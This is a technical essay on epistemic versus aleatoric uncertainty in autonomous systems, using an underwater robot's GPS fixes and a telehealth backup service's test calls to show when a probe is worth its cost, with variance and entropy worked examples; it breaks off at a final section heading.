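# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in autonomous systems, and when a probe is worth its cost

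## Two kinds of uncertainty and a robot that can pay for a position fix

Autonomous systems, such as delivery drones, driverless cars and the software that shifts work between servers in a data centre, are machines and programs that choose actions without a person directing each step. They nearly always act on incomplete information, and engineers and statisticians sort the resulting uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge of something that is already fixed, such as a robot's present position. Aleatoric uncertainty (engineers often write "aleatory") comes from variation that the system's model treats as chance, such as the next push of an ocean current. A system can often reduce its epistemic uncertainty by taking a measurement or running a test. But measurements take time, energy or money, and a robot that measures too often may run out of power before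 it finishes its job.

*Formal Synthesis of Uncertainty Reduction Controllers* (Carwehl, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an underwater robot from UNDERSEA, a test case that Gerasimou and colleagues published in 2017 for researchers who study self-adaptive systems. These systems change their own settings or behaviour while they run. The robot must measure the sea's temperature or salinity to a required accuracy with limited energy, and it can switch its sensors on and off and change speed as conditions change. Carwehl and colleagues add a perimeter that the robot must stay inside and rocks that it must not hit. To avoid the rocks, the robot needs to know its position, but currents that are hard to model keep pushing it off course. GPS signals do not reach a submerged receiver, so the robot has to surface for a fix, which takes a good deal of time and energy.

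Surfacing for a GPS fix is a probe, an action a system takes to gain information at a cost. The position the receiver reports is the reading, which may contain error. Probes need not involve sensors. The same paper also describes a telehealth system that relies on outside providers to analyse the vital signs of patients at home, order medication and alert a medical team. If a provider fails, the system switches to a backup. The backup may have failed too, so the system should call it now and then to check, but every test call adds load. *Towards Uncertainty Reduction Tactics for Behavior Adaptation* (Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp, 2022) mentions a mobile robot that moves to get a second view of a scene.

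### A belief about position

Between fixes, the robot must estimate its position. It can do this from its last known position and its speed and heading since then, a method navigators call dead reckoning. This ignores the effect of the current. Listing the possible positions with a probability for each is more useful than giving a single best guess, because the list shows how far off the robot might be. Such a list, with probabilities that add up to one, is a probability distribution. A system's belief is the distribution it assigns to the possible states of the world at a given moment. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes the belief as a summary of all the system's observations and actions so far.

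To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot is heading north and can be in only one of five places across its planned track. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Position | Probability | Squared distance from the average (m²) | Probability × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m west | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |
| 10 m west | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| On the track | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 m east | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
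| 20 m east | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |

The average position lies on the track. The variance measures how widely the possible positions spread around that average. It is the sum of the squared distances from the average, each multiplied by the probability of that position, as the last two columns show. Here the variance is 100 square metres. People usually quote its square root, the standard deviation, because it is in metres, and here it is 10 metres. Real positions vary continuously, but the same idea applies.

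The danger to the robot depends on how close the rocks are to its track as well as on the standard deviation of its position. If a line of rocks runs 20 metres east of the track, a standard deviation of 10 metres means there is a 5 per cent chance that the robot has already drifted onto it. If the nearest rock is 200 metres away, the same standard deviation hardly matters.

The system revises its belief after each reading. Badings and colleagues describe a robot that detects obstacles with a noisy sensor. If the robot takes every reading as correct, it may eventually make a disastrous decision. If it instead weighs each reading by the probability that the reading is correct, it grows more confident over time about where the obstacles are.

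### Missing knowledge and chance

The 10 metres in the example measure what the robot doesn't know about its position. The robot is in one particular place, and a ship overhead with good sonar could locate it. The current's push over the next minute has not happened yet, and the robot's model can only give probabilities for it. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito et al., 2026), which is about the safety of buildings and other structures, treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer who analyses it.

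Uncertainty about a chance event becomes missing knowledge once the event has happened. After the current pushes the robot, the distance it moved is a fact that the robot lacks. A US National Academies panel that reviewed guidance on earthquake hazards illustrated this change with a coin flip in *Treatment of Uncertainty*. The uncertainty is all aleatory before the flip and becomes epistemic, in the same amount, once the coin has landed but is still covered. Carwehl and colleagues can therefore call the uncertainty about the robot's position epistemic even though a variable current causes it. A position fix goes out of date because the current keeps adding displacements that the robot has not observed.

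The panel used the coin to question whether the type of uncertainty matters to the bet, since a rational person should bet the same way before the flip and after it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when an agent has to decide immediately, but they argue that an agent can often delay the decision or first do something to reduce its uncertainty. Their example is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about a coin flip, but could easily look it up. The underwater robot has a similar option, because it can surface before it commits to a route past the rocks. If it had no such option and only one decision to make, it would lose little by lumping the two kinds of uncertainty together.

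Both kinds of uncertainty often occur in the same system. Badings and colleagues describe a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. That uncertainty is epistemic, and weighing the car reduces it. But if the same force is applied to the car several times, the car reaches a slightly different speed each time, for reasons too complicated to determine. They class this variation as aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty can also concern the probabilities of random events. Li and colleagues give the example of wind on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, and more data improve the estimate. Similarly, the current's next push is random in the robot's model, but the robot could learn the current's average strength and direction.

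*Aleatory* comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and *epistemic* from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as *It's all in your head* (2026) explains. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the modern idea of probability appeared around 1660 with two meanings, degree of belief and statistical frequency. Daston (2007) reports in *The History of Emergences* that later scholars have disputed his account of its origins while continuing to ask his question. Earthquake engineers have used the two terms widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. For risk analysis more broadly, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) proposed in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that modellers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a possibility of reducing it. Gruber, Schenk and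 colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the terms' entry into machine learning to work by Senge and colleagues in 2014 and by Kendall and Gal in 2017, after which the terms spread through research on deep neural networks. The meaning also narrowed, because machine-learning researchers often consider only more training data as a way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, while earlier writers also counted expert judgement, new variables and better models.

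### Where a probe enters the control loop

Self-adaptive systems use a feedback loop to keep meeting their goals for performance, reliability and cost when conditions change, or to degrade gracefully when they cannot meet them. *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop that monitors the system and its surroundings to collect data that was unavailable before the system was running, analyses the situation, plans alternative configurations and executes the changes. The steps draw on shared knowledge, and their initials give the loop its usual name, MAPE, or MAPE-K with the knowledge included.

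In one pass, the underwater robot might monitor its depth, heading and speed, then analyse these data by updating its belief about its position and estimating how likely it is to be near a rock. It would then plan by comparing holding course, slowing down and swinging wide, execute whichever looks best, and begin the next pass.

In this plain version, information arrives only at the monitoring step, from whatever sensors happen to be running. Surfacing for GPS is different because the robot has to plan and execute the climb like any other manoeuvre, which takes time and energy, and the reading comes back through the monitoring step afterwards. So the planning step needs the option of gathering information first, as well as holding course, slowing down and swinging wide. Carwehl and colleagues use a separate controller above the ordinary loop to decide when to probe. This controller has to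 work from the robot's estimated position because the robot doesn't know its true position.

They contrast this with what they call blanket monitoring, in which a system routinely watches all of its components and its environment. They say most self-adaptive systems either do that or simply adapt to the uncertainty they have, and few gather new information selectively. Monitoring remains popular. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of systems in which software controls physical processes, lists monitoring during operation among the main remedies for uncertainty.

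Constant measurement is fine when each reading uses few resources. Reading a pressure gauge to find the robot's depth uses almost none, so the robot may as well do it every second. Constant GPS, however, would keep the robot at the surface, where it could not take measurements at depth. In a simplified case that Carwehl and colleagues tested, with a robot on a grid, one position fix had the same cost as five moves, so a fix after every move would make a trip cost six times as much.

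A fixed timetable uses fewer resources, but the robot surfaces as often in open water as among the rocks. Carwehl and colleagues would have the robot surface according to need, judged from its speed, its estimated distance to the nearest rock or boundary, and the estimated speed and direction of the current. The need depends on the decision at hand as well as on the size of the uncertainty. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) adopts a definition by the software engineer Danny Weyns that also ties uncertainty to decisions: uncertainty is any departure from deterministic knowledge that may lower confidence in the system's decisions about how to adapt. In the grid tests, however, a fixed timetable was competitive with surfacing by need when the required success rate was low.

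### The claim about what probes can reduce

Carwehl and colleagues write that services such as GPS can make a system's estimates more precise where those estimates suffer from epistemic uncertainty. They add in a footnote that the services may have aleatoric uncertainty of their own, which they define as irreducible and attribute, for instance, to natural variability. Their example is the robot's GPS, which can give its location only "with a certain accuracy". Surfacing would therefore reduce the 10-metre standard deviation of the belief in the table above, but not to zero.

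The paper assumes this division and does not test it. Its models have the localisation service return the robot's exact position, and it leaves imperfect sensors and services to future work. "Irreducible" can only mean irreducible with the equipment and time the robot has, since a robot that stays at the surface and averages several readings may get a smaller error than one reading would give, and a better receiver would have less error to begin with. Anyone who wants to check whether probing reduces only epistemic uncertainty must first say what the system can measure and which parts of the world its model treats as chance.

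Anyone who builds such a robot, or has to judge whether it is safe to launch, first needs to know what the robot can learn from its probes. The next consideration is how uncertain the robot is, since one that is sure of its position to within a metre has little reason to surface. Whether a fix is worthwhile depends on how much it is likely to improve the choice of route, weighed against the time and energy the climb takes. The builder also has to decide when the robot should probe over a whole mission, because a fix goes stale and the energy used to get it is gone. Some uncertainty will remain whatever the schedule, so the robot still has to decide how far to stay from the rocks.

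## Why a probe reduces missing knowledge but not chance

The telehealth system is a simpler example than the robot for showing why a probe can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. The system must predict whether its backup provider will respond if the main one fails. Ignoring the cost of test calls for now, suppose that the backup succeeds on a fixed but unknown fraction p of calls, and that each call succeeds or fails independently of the others. Before any test, the system treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

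These assumptions make up the system's model, which stays fixed while the system tests. The value of p is fixed but unknown, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. Even someone who knew p would be uncertain about the result of the next call, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (Agrell, Dahl and Hafver, 2021) makes the same distinction for digital twins, which are simulations that engineers update with data from the particular physical system being simulated. For any given value of the parameter, uncertainty about the outcome is purely aleatoric. Because nobody knows the value, the overall uncertainty about the outcome is a mixture of both kinds.

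### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the result of the next call, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about Y into two terms:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | p]) + E[Var(Y | p)]

Var is the variance, E is the average weighted by probability, and the vertical bar means "given". E[Y | p] is the average result expected when p is known, and Var(Y | p) is the variance that remains. The first term on the right measures how much E[Y | p] varies across the possible values of p. It falls to zero once the system knows p, so it is the epistemic term. The second is the variance that remains even when p is known, averaged over the possible values of p, so it is the aleatoric term. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses these labels for the two terms.

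Both terms become simple when the result can only be 1 or 0. Someone who knows p expects an average result of p. The result lies 1 − p away from that average with probability p, and p away from it with probability 1 − p, which gives a variance of p(1 − p). Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore write the split as

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

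When every value of p is equally likely, the average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3. The epistemic term is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, or 0.083. The aleatoric term is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or 0.167. They add up to 0.250.

Sale and colleagues also explain what the two terms measure in practice. Suppose the system must forecast the probability that the next call will succeed, and its penalty is the squared difference between that forecast and the result. Its best forecast is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.250. If it knew p beforehand, the expected penalty would be 0.167, so not knowing p adds 0.083.

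The forecast alone does not show how much a test would help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a coin whose bias is completely unknown and a coin known to be fair both get a forecast of one half for heads. The table applies their comparison to the backup service and adds a service that either always works or never does.

| Belief about p | Total variance | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Expected total after one test call |
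|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

A test call is useless in the first row and settles everything in the last.

### Ten test calls

The system now makes ten test calls, and eight succeed. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by the probability of these results given that value, which is p⁸(1 − p)². The average of p becomes 9/12, or 0.75, so the total variance of the next result is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance of p is now 0.014, which leaves 0.173 for the aleatoric term. The table continues the example, assuming that the service keeps succeeding on 80 per cent of calls.

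| Test calls | Successes | Forecast for the next call | Total variance | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0.0144 | 0.1731 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.794 | 0.1635 | 0.0016 | 0.1619 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.799 | 0.1604 | 0.0002 | 0.1602 |

With this starting belief, the epistemic share of the total after N calls is always 1/(N + 3), whatever the results. This share is a third at the start, a thirteenth after ten calls and about a thousandth after a thousand. The total levels off near 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2.

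The aleatoric term rose slightly over the first ten calls, from 0.167 to 0.173, although the service had not become more erratic. Its true variance is fixed at p(1 − p), but p is unknown, so the system estimates the variance by averaging p(1 − p) over the possible values of p, weighted by their probability. Before the first call, values near 0 and 1, which would make the service highly predictable, lowered this average. The eight successes and two failures made those values unlikely and gave evidence that the service is fairly random, so the estimate rose. Ten successes out of ten would have cut it to 0.071.

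A system's early estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can therefore be badly wrong. If the service succeeds on 99 per cent of calls, its true variance is about 0.01, and the system's first estimate is 17 times too high. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) criticise machine-learning researchers for overlooking this. They argue that the usual "aleatoric" quantity is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and they show with very simple models that this estimate can be poor when data are scarce.

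### Why test calls leave the chance alone

The system forecasts whether the next call will succeed by averaging the probability of success at each value of p, weighted by its belief about p. In Agrell and colleagues' formulation, new information changes the belief about the parameter (here, p) but not the probabilities of the outcome given the parameter.

This works because the calls are independent once p is given. If the system already knew that p was 0.8, a log of the last thousand calls wouldn't help it predict the next one. The log helps only because the system doesn't know p. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) includes the same independence condition in its definition of a prediction problem, but also shows that a given set of probes may be unable to reduce some epistemic uncertainty.

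The condition also determines the expected effect of a test on each term. Suppose the system plans two test calls and, from its starting belief, two, one and no successes are equally likely. The aleatoric estimate would become 0.15 after two successes or none, and 0.20 after one. These outcomes average 0.167, the estimate's starting value. The epistemic term would become 0.0375 after two successes or none, and 0.05 after one, which averages 0.042, half its starting value. Individual results can raise or lower the aleatoric estimate, but its expected value stays the same, so the whole expected fall in the total comes from the epistemic term.

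A reading that depends directly on the outcome can break this pattern, as an example from Young shows. A coin has landed under a cover, and an unrelated switch is in a hidden position. Knowing the switch position would not help anyone guess the coin, so all the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric in a model whose only unknown parameter is the switch position. A sensor then reports that the two match, heads with up or tails with down. The coin is as uncertain as before, but anyone who looks at the switch can now tell how the coin landed. The reading has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without reducing the total. Test calls to the backup can't do this, because they are linked to the next call only through p.

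Changing the model can also move the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, distinguishes collecting more samples, which reduces epistemic uncertainty, from measuring more features of each sample, which can reduce the aleatoric part. Suppose the system knows that the backup succeeds on 75 per cent of calls overall, then learns that the rate is 95 per cent at night and 55 per cent by day. If half the calls come at night, taking the time of day into account lowers the average variance from 0.1875 to 0.1475, although the variance for daytime calls rises to 0.2475. If the system had to learn these rates from test calls, it would have to estimate two rates instead of one from the same number of calls. The rest of the argument keeps the model fixed.

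### The same split in bits

Many papers on machine learning measure uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. For an event with probability q, the entropy is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a probability of 90 per cent has 0.47 bits, and a certain event has none. The split has the same form as before:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | p)] + I(Y; p)

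H(Y) is the entropy of the next result. The aleatoric term, E[H(Y | p)], is the entropy that would remain if p were known, averaged over the possible values of p. The epistemic term, I(Y; p), is the mutual information between the result and p, which is the average amount by which learning p would lower the entropy of the result. Before any test, the backup's total of 1.00 bit splits into 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. After eight successes in ten calls, the total is 0.81 bits. The aleatoric estimate has again risen slightly, to 0.75, while the epistemic term has fallen to 0.06.

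Mutual information is symmetric, so the epistemic term is also the amount the system can expect to learn about the unknown parameter by observing the outcome, as Depeweg and colleagues show. The first test call should yield 0.28 bits about p, and the eleventh only 0.06.

Learning about p is different from predicting the next call. The first test call lowers the expected entropy of the call after it by only 0.08 bits. By Young's exact formula, this reduction equals the information the test carries about the parameter, minus the information it would still carry for someone who had already seen the outcome to be predicted, which here is 0.28 − 0.20 bits. A system that chose its tests by how much they revealed about its parameters could work on details that hardly affect the forecast it needs.

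Choosing by total uncertainty can be worse than choosing by epistemic uncertainty, because the total is also high where the outcome is noisy. Depeweg and colleagues compared the two rules on three artificial problems, using a neural network's uncertainty estimates to decide which data to collect next. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave clearly better predictions on two of the problems. On the third, the results were similar because both kinds of uncertainty were high in the same places.

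Variance and entropy can rank two epistemic uncertainties differently. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 for one service, and equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0 for another. The variance of p is 0.01 for both, but the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first and 0.11 for the second. Sale and colleagues consider this a flaw in entropy, because they think that shifting a belief along the scale without changing its spread should leave its epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Bickford Smith and colleagues would choose the measure based on the decision being made. A system penalized for squared errors should use variance, and one with a logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident mistakes severely, should use entropy.

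### How chance becomes an unknown fact

A test call reveals its own result and also changes the belief about p. Agrell and colleagues distinguish these effects: observing an outcome removes all uncertainty about that outcome, but it changes the forecast of a new outcome only by changing the belief about the parameter.

Settled facts matter more for the underwater robot, because its position now depends on the past pushes of the current. Suppose the robot's speed and heading are known, a GPS fix is exact, and each minute the current pushes the robot east or west by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 2 metres. The pushes are independent, so each adds 4 square metres to the variance of the robot's position. The law of total variance then splits uncertainty about where the robot will be in one minute into uncertainty about where it is now and uncertainty about the next push.

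| Moment | Epistemic: present position (m²) | Aleatoric: next minute's push (m²) | Total for one minute ahead (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a fix | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| Just after the fix | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One minute later | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Twenty-five minutes later | 100 | 4 | 104 |

The fix removes 100 square metres of accumulated drift, but not the 4 square metres that the next minute's push will add. Once that push has happened, its 4 square metres are epistemic uncertainty, which another fix could remove, while the uncertainty from the following push is still aleatoric. After 25 minutes the robot is as uncertain as it was before it surfaced.

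The planning models that Badings and colleagues survey represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Transition probabilities describe the random effects of actions by giving the chance of each next state for each action. The belief describes uncertainty about the present state. A reading changes the belief but not the transition probabilities. If those probabilities are uncertain, perhaps because the current has a steady component that the robot hasn't measured, several fixes in a row can reveal that component, just as test calls reveal p. The fixes then also improve the forecast of the next push, but only by reducing its epistemic uncertainty.

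A system that ignores change over time can become confident and wrong. *BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a success probability that swung between 0.2 and 0.8, and gave several learning methods 15 trials at each step. The method that treated the probability as fixed grew steadily more certain and settled near the long-run average, so it failed to follow the swings. A model that allows for change increases its uncertainty between readings and reduces it when a reading arrives, as in the robot's table. A backup service that its provider updates every week probably needs to be modeled the same way.

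### Expected and actual reduction

The reductions described so far are mostly averages over the readings the system might get, and a single reading can increase the variance. Suppose the backup has succeeded on its first eight calls. The average of p is 0.9 and its variance is 0.0082. If the ninth call fails, the variance rises to 0.0124. If it succeeds, the variance falls to 0.0069. The system gives failure a probability of only 10 per cent, so the expected variance after the call is 0.9 × 0.0069 + 0.1 × 0.0124 = 0.0074, slightly below the original 0.0082.

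The average can never rise if the system updates by exact Bayesian rules, and the law of total variance gives the reason. Nassar and colleagues apply the law to the unknown parameter, with the new reading as the thing that becomes known:

Var(p) = E[Var(p | reading)] + Var(E[p | reading])

The first term on the right is the expected variance after the reading. The second measures how far the reading is likely to move the estimate, and it cannot be negative, so the first term cannot exceed the current variance. In the example, 0.0082 is the sum of 0.0074 and 0.0007, allowing for rounding. If no possible reading would change the estimate of p, the expected variance after the reading equals the current variance.

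The average in this formula uses the system's own forecast of the reading. Nassar and colleagues write that the variance falls in expectation however the data are really distributed, which is too strong. If the backup that succeeded eight times in a row actually works only half the time, the ninth call is as likely to fail as to succeed, and the average variance after it is 0.0096, higher than before. Bickford Smith and colleagues more carefully distinguish the actual reduction from a given set of data, which may be negative, from the expected reduction under the process that really generates the data. A system rarely knows that process, so in practice it has to use its own model instead.

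A rise in variance after a surprise is usually appropriate. Eight successes in a row had made the system fairly confident, and the failure is evidence that it was too confident. A larger variance also means that further tests can reduce the system's uncertainty by more.

In some models, no reading can make the robot less certain of its position. Suppose both the robot's position and the error in the GPS reading follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the variance after an ordinary reading as (1 − α)P, where P is the variance before the reading, R is the variance of the reading's error, and α is P/(P + R). The formula does not include the position that the receiver reports, so if P is 100 square metres and R is 25, the variance falls to 20 whatever the reading.

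That guarantee no longer holds once the model allows for a faulty reading or a sudden real change. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* includes both possibilities, and *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) derives a similar formula for a sudden change alone. In each case the new variance includes an extra term that grows as the estimates under the different explanations move further apart. Suppose the receiver puts the robot 40 metres east of its estimated position, and that after this reading a sound reading and a faulty one are equally likely. If the reading is sound, the best estimate moves 32 metres east, with a variance of 20 square metres. If it is faulty, the estimate does not change, and the variance is 100. The average of the two variances is 60, and the difference between the estimates adds ½ × ½ ×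 32² = 256. The total is 316 square metres, so the standard deviation has grown from 10 metres to nearly 18, which would be a good reason to take a second reading before the robot dives.

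## Sorting a system's uncertainties by what its probes can reach

The telehealth system had one unknown, p, and every test call gave it some information about p. Most systems have many unknowns, and their probes bear on only some of them. However often the underwater robot surfaces for a GPS fix, it learns nothing about rocks missing from its chart, although those rocks are as fixed as its own position. Before working out what a probe is worth, a builder has to find out which uncertainties the probe can reduce at all. Four questions sort most cases:

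1. Has the event already happened? If it has, or if the quantity is fixed for some other reason, the uncertainty is missing knowledge. If it has not, no reading can report the outcome, though a reading may improve the forecast.
2. Does any available reading depend on it? A reading helps only if it would tend to come out differently were the unknown different.
3. Can the reading arrive before the decision, and will it still be true then?
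4. Would another instrument or a richer model turn the apparent chance into a fact that someone could know?

The table applies these questions to six of the robot's uncertainties, for the case where its only probe is a GPS fix and it has worked only in its home bay.

| Uncertainty | Already fixed? | Do available readings depend on it? | In time, and still true? | Another instrument or model? | Result |
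|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's present position | Yes | Yes | Yes, until drift makes the fix stale | Not needed | Epistemic, within reach |
| Next push of the current | No | No, once the robot knows the current's average | No reading to wait for | A current meter or tide model might predict part of it | Aleatoric in the present model |
| Current's average strength | Yes, while conditions last | Yes, if the robot compares two or more fixes | Yes, if the current stays steady | A current meter would be quicker | Epistemic, within reach |
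| Constant receiver error | Yes | Only in sum with the robot's position | Yes, because the error does not change | A fix at a surveyed point would reveal it | Epistemic, largely out of reach at sea |
| Unmapped rock | Yes | No | Sonar would have to find it before the robot arrived | Sonar | Epistemic, out of reach |
| Behaviour in untested water | Yes | No, if that water differs in unknown ways from the bay | A trial would have to come before the mission | A trial in that water | Epistemic, out of reach from the bay |

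The robot needs more than one reading to find the current's average strength. If the random pushes have a standard deviation of 2 metres a minute, as in the earlier example, two exact fixes 25 minutes apart give the average drift with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres a minute. Fixes 100 minutes apart cut this to 0.2. But if the tide turns during those 100 minutes, the more precise estimate will be out of date.

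Sometimes a test is possible but comes too late for the decision at hand. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector's false alarms. Operators may have a good estimate of how often these occur but still be unable to predict whether one will occur on a particular day. They can't reduce that uncertainty on the spot, but they can address it later by testing the detector further. Similarly, a sonar survey next month would help the robot's later missions but not today's.

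### Why the labels depend on the model

Whether another instrument or model could reduce an uncertainty is the hardest question to answer, because it depends on what the builder can think of and afford. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen proposed calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatoric otherwise. Under that definition, two competent engineers could classify their uncertainty about the current's next push differently because only one of them owns a current meter.

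Even the uncertainty about a fair die roll, the standard example of chance, changes its label in this way. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the modeller's inputs, and count everything else as epistemic. If the modeller has measured nothing about the throw, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If someone could measure the die's starting position and every rotation, the result would be predictable and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. They conclude that we can distinguish the two kinds only relative to a particular model and its data.

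However, in standard quantum mechanics the moment at which a radioactive atom decays is random by physical law, so no richer model could predict it (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). Outside the quantum domain, irreducible uncertainty is irreducible more in practice than in principle, according to *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012), a study for the US Department of Energy's work on ageing nuclear reactors. Uncertainty about the pushes of an ocean current is irreducible only in this practical sense.

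A model that is too simple can make a regular pattern look random. Suppose the tide carries the robot 6 metres east every minute for six hours, then 6 metres west every minute for the next six, and the usual random pushes add a variance of 4 square metres a minute. In a model without tides, the combined pushes average zero and have a variance of 6² + 4 = 40 square metres a minute. If the model also treats each minute's push as independent, it gives the robot's position a standard deviation of about 32 metres after 25 minutes, but the robot will be about 150 metres off its track. A model with a tide table would predict the 150 metres and treat only the variance of 4 square metres a minute as random.

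More GPS fixes would not correct the simple model's drift forecasts while the model has no term for the tide. Haußmann and colleagues call this error model bias and class it as epistemic because a better model would remove it, even though unlimited data would not. *JUCAL* notes that when all the models in a group are too restricted, the usual way of splitting their uncertainty counts the error as aleatoric instead. A builder who finds a large aleatoric term should therefore check the errors for a pattern before accepting them as noise.

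The tide also shows why the wrong label can be dangerous. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider it useful to sort uncertainties because this shows which ones might be reduced, but they put more weight on how it helps modellers account for dependence between events. A modeller who mistakes a shared unknown for separate bits of chance may miss that it makes events depend on each other. All the pushes in one hour share the direction of the tide, so they add up instead of cancelling. The backup provider is a starker example. If every value of p is equally likely, the chance that the next ten calls will all fail is 1 in 11. An engineer who treated each call as a separate coin flip would put it at 1 in 1,024.

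New measurements can also shrink the aleatoric part, as knowing the time of day did for the backup provider. *JUCAL* describes a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Adding the location explains much of the difference between houses with the same price and area. A new feature can even remove the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of objects that overlap when plotted on one feature and separate completely when a second is added.

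The extra measurement adds epistemic uncertainty, which *JUCAL* says typically rises when a model gains features, especially ones that turn out not to be very useful. If a current meter let the robot predict three-quarters of the variance in each push, the aleatoric part would fall from 4 square metres a minute to 1. But the robot would have to learn how the meter's readings relate to its drift, and until it did, its forecasts might be worse than before.

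Unwin and colleagues tested whether relabelling inputs as epistemic or aleatory changes the conclusions of an engineering study. Their model predicted the pressure at which a cracked weld in a reactor would rupture. They ran it in two nested loops, drawing values for the epistemic inputs in the outer loop and for the aleatory inputs in the inner one. They then moved inputs between the loops and compared several summaries that a decision-maker might use. One summary pooled all the results, so the labels could not affect it. Another took the average rupture pressure in each inner loop and reported how far those averages spread. That spread reflects only the inputs labelled epistemic, so moving an input can change it even when nothing about the weld has changed. They described their analysis as limited, but concluded that a study's insights are unlikely to survive relabelling in general if analysts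 keep the two kinds apart. An analyst who reports the kinds separately therefore needs to justify each label.

### One bit that more of the same data cannot remove

The uncertainties discussed so far are called aleatoric but turn out to be reducible. Young proves that uncertainty can also be entirely epistemic and still remain after any amount of data. The proof uses an abstract example with two regions. The robot's home bay and a strait it has never entered can stand in for them.

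In the bay, the current carries the robot east or west at random on each trip, with equal probability. In the strait, the current always carries it the same way, but nobody knows which way, and the two directions are equally likely. The strait's direction doesn't affect the current in the bay. The robot has to forecast which way the strait will carry it.

Before any trips, the forecast is even and its entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knew which way the strait runs would have no uncertainty left, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. Any sequence of easts and wests that the robot logs in the bay has the same probability whether the strait runs east or west, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both directions by the same factor, and each stays at one half. By Young's Theorem 1, the robot still has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty about the strait after a million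 trips in the bay, and one trip through the strait removes all of it.

Theorem 2 allows for noise. Suppose the strait carries the robot in its usual direction on only 90 per cent of trips. The table gives the uncertainty about the next trip through the strait, averaged over the results the robot might get.

| Trips logged | Epistemic (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any number in the bay, none in the strait | 0.53 | 0.47 |
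| One in the strait | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Two in the strait | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Three in the strait | 0.06 | 0.47 |

If ε is the probability that the strait carries the robot the unusual way, Young shows that the epistemic uncertainty after k trips is at most (2√(ε(1 − ε)))ᵏ nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With ε = 0.1, the base is 0.6, so the bound falls by 40 per cent with each trip. With ε = 0.4, the base is 0.98 and the bound falls by only 2 per cent, because a strait that usually runs east and one that usually runs west then produce similar logs. Trips in the bay do not reduce the epistemic uncertainty at all.

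Real data are seldom split so cleanly, and a few of the robot's routine trips might pass through the strait. Young proves that the epistemic part then shrinks towards zero, but the number of trips needed is inversely proportional to the share that pass through the strait. If one trip in a thousand does, there is a 61 per cent chance that a log of 500 trips contains none. A robot that can make only a limited number of trips would be little better off than one that never left the bay, and it would learn more from a single deliberate trip through the strait.

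### Three parts instead of two

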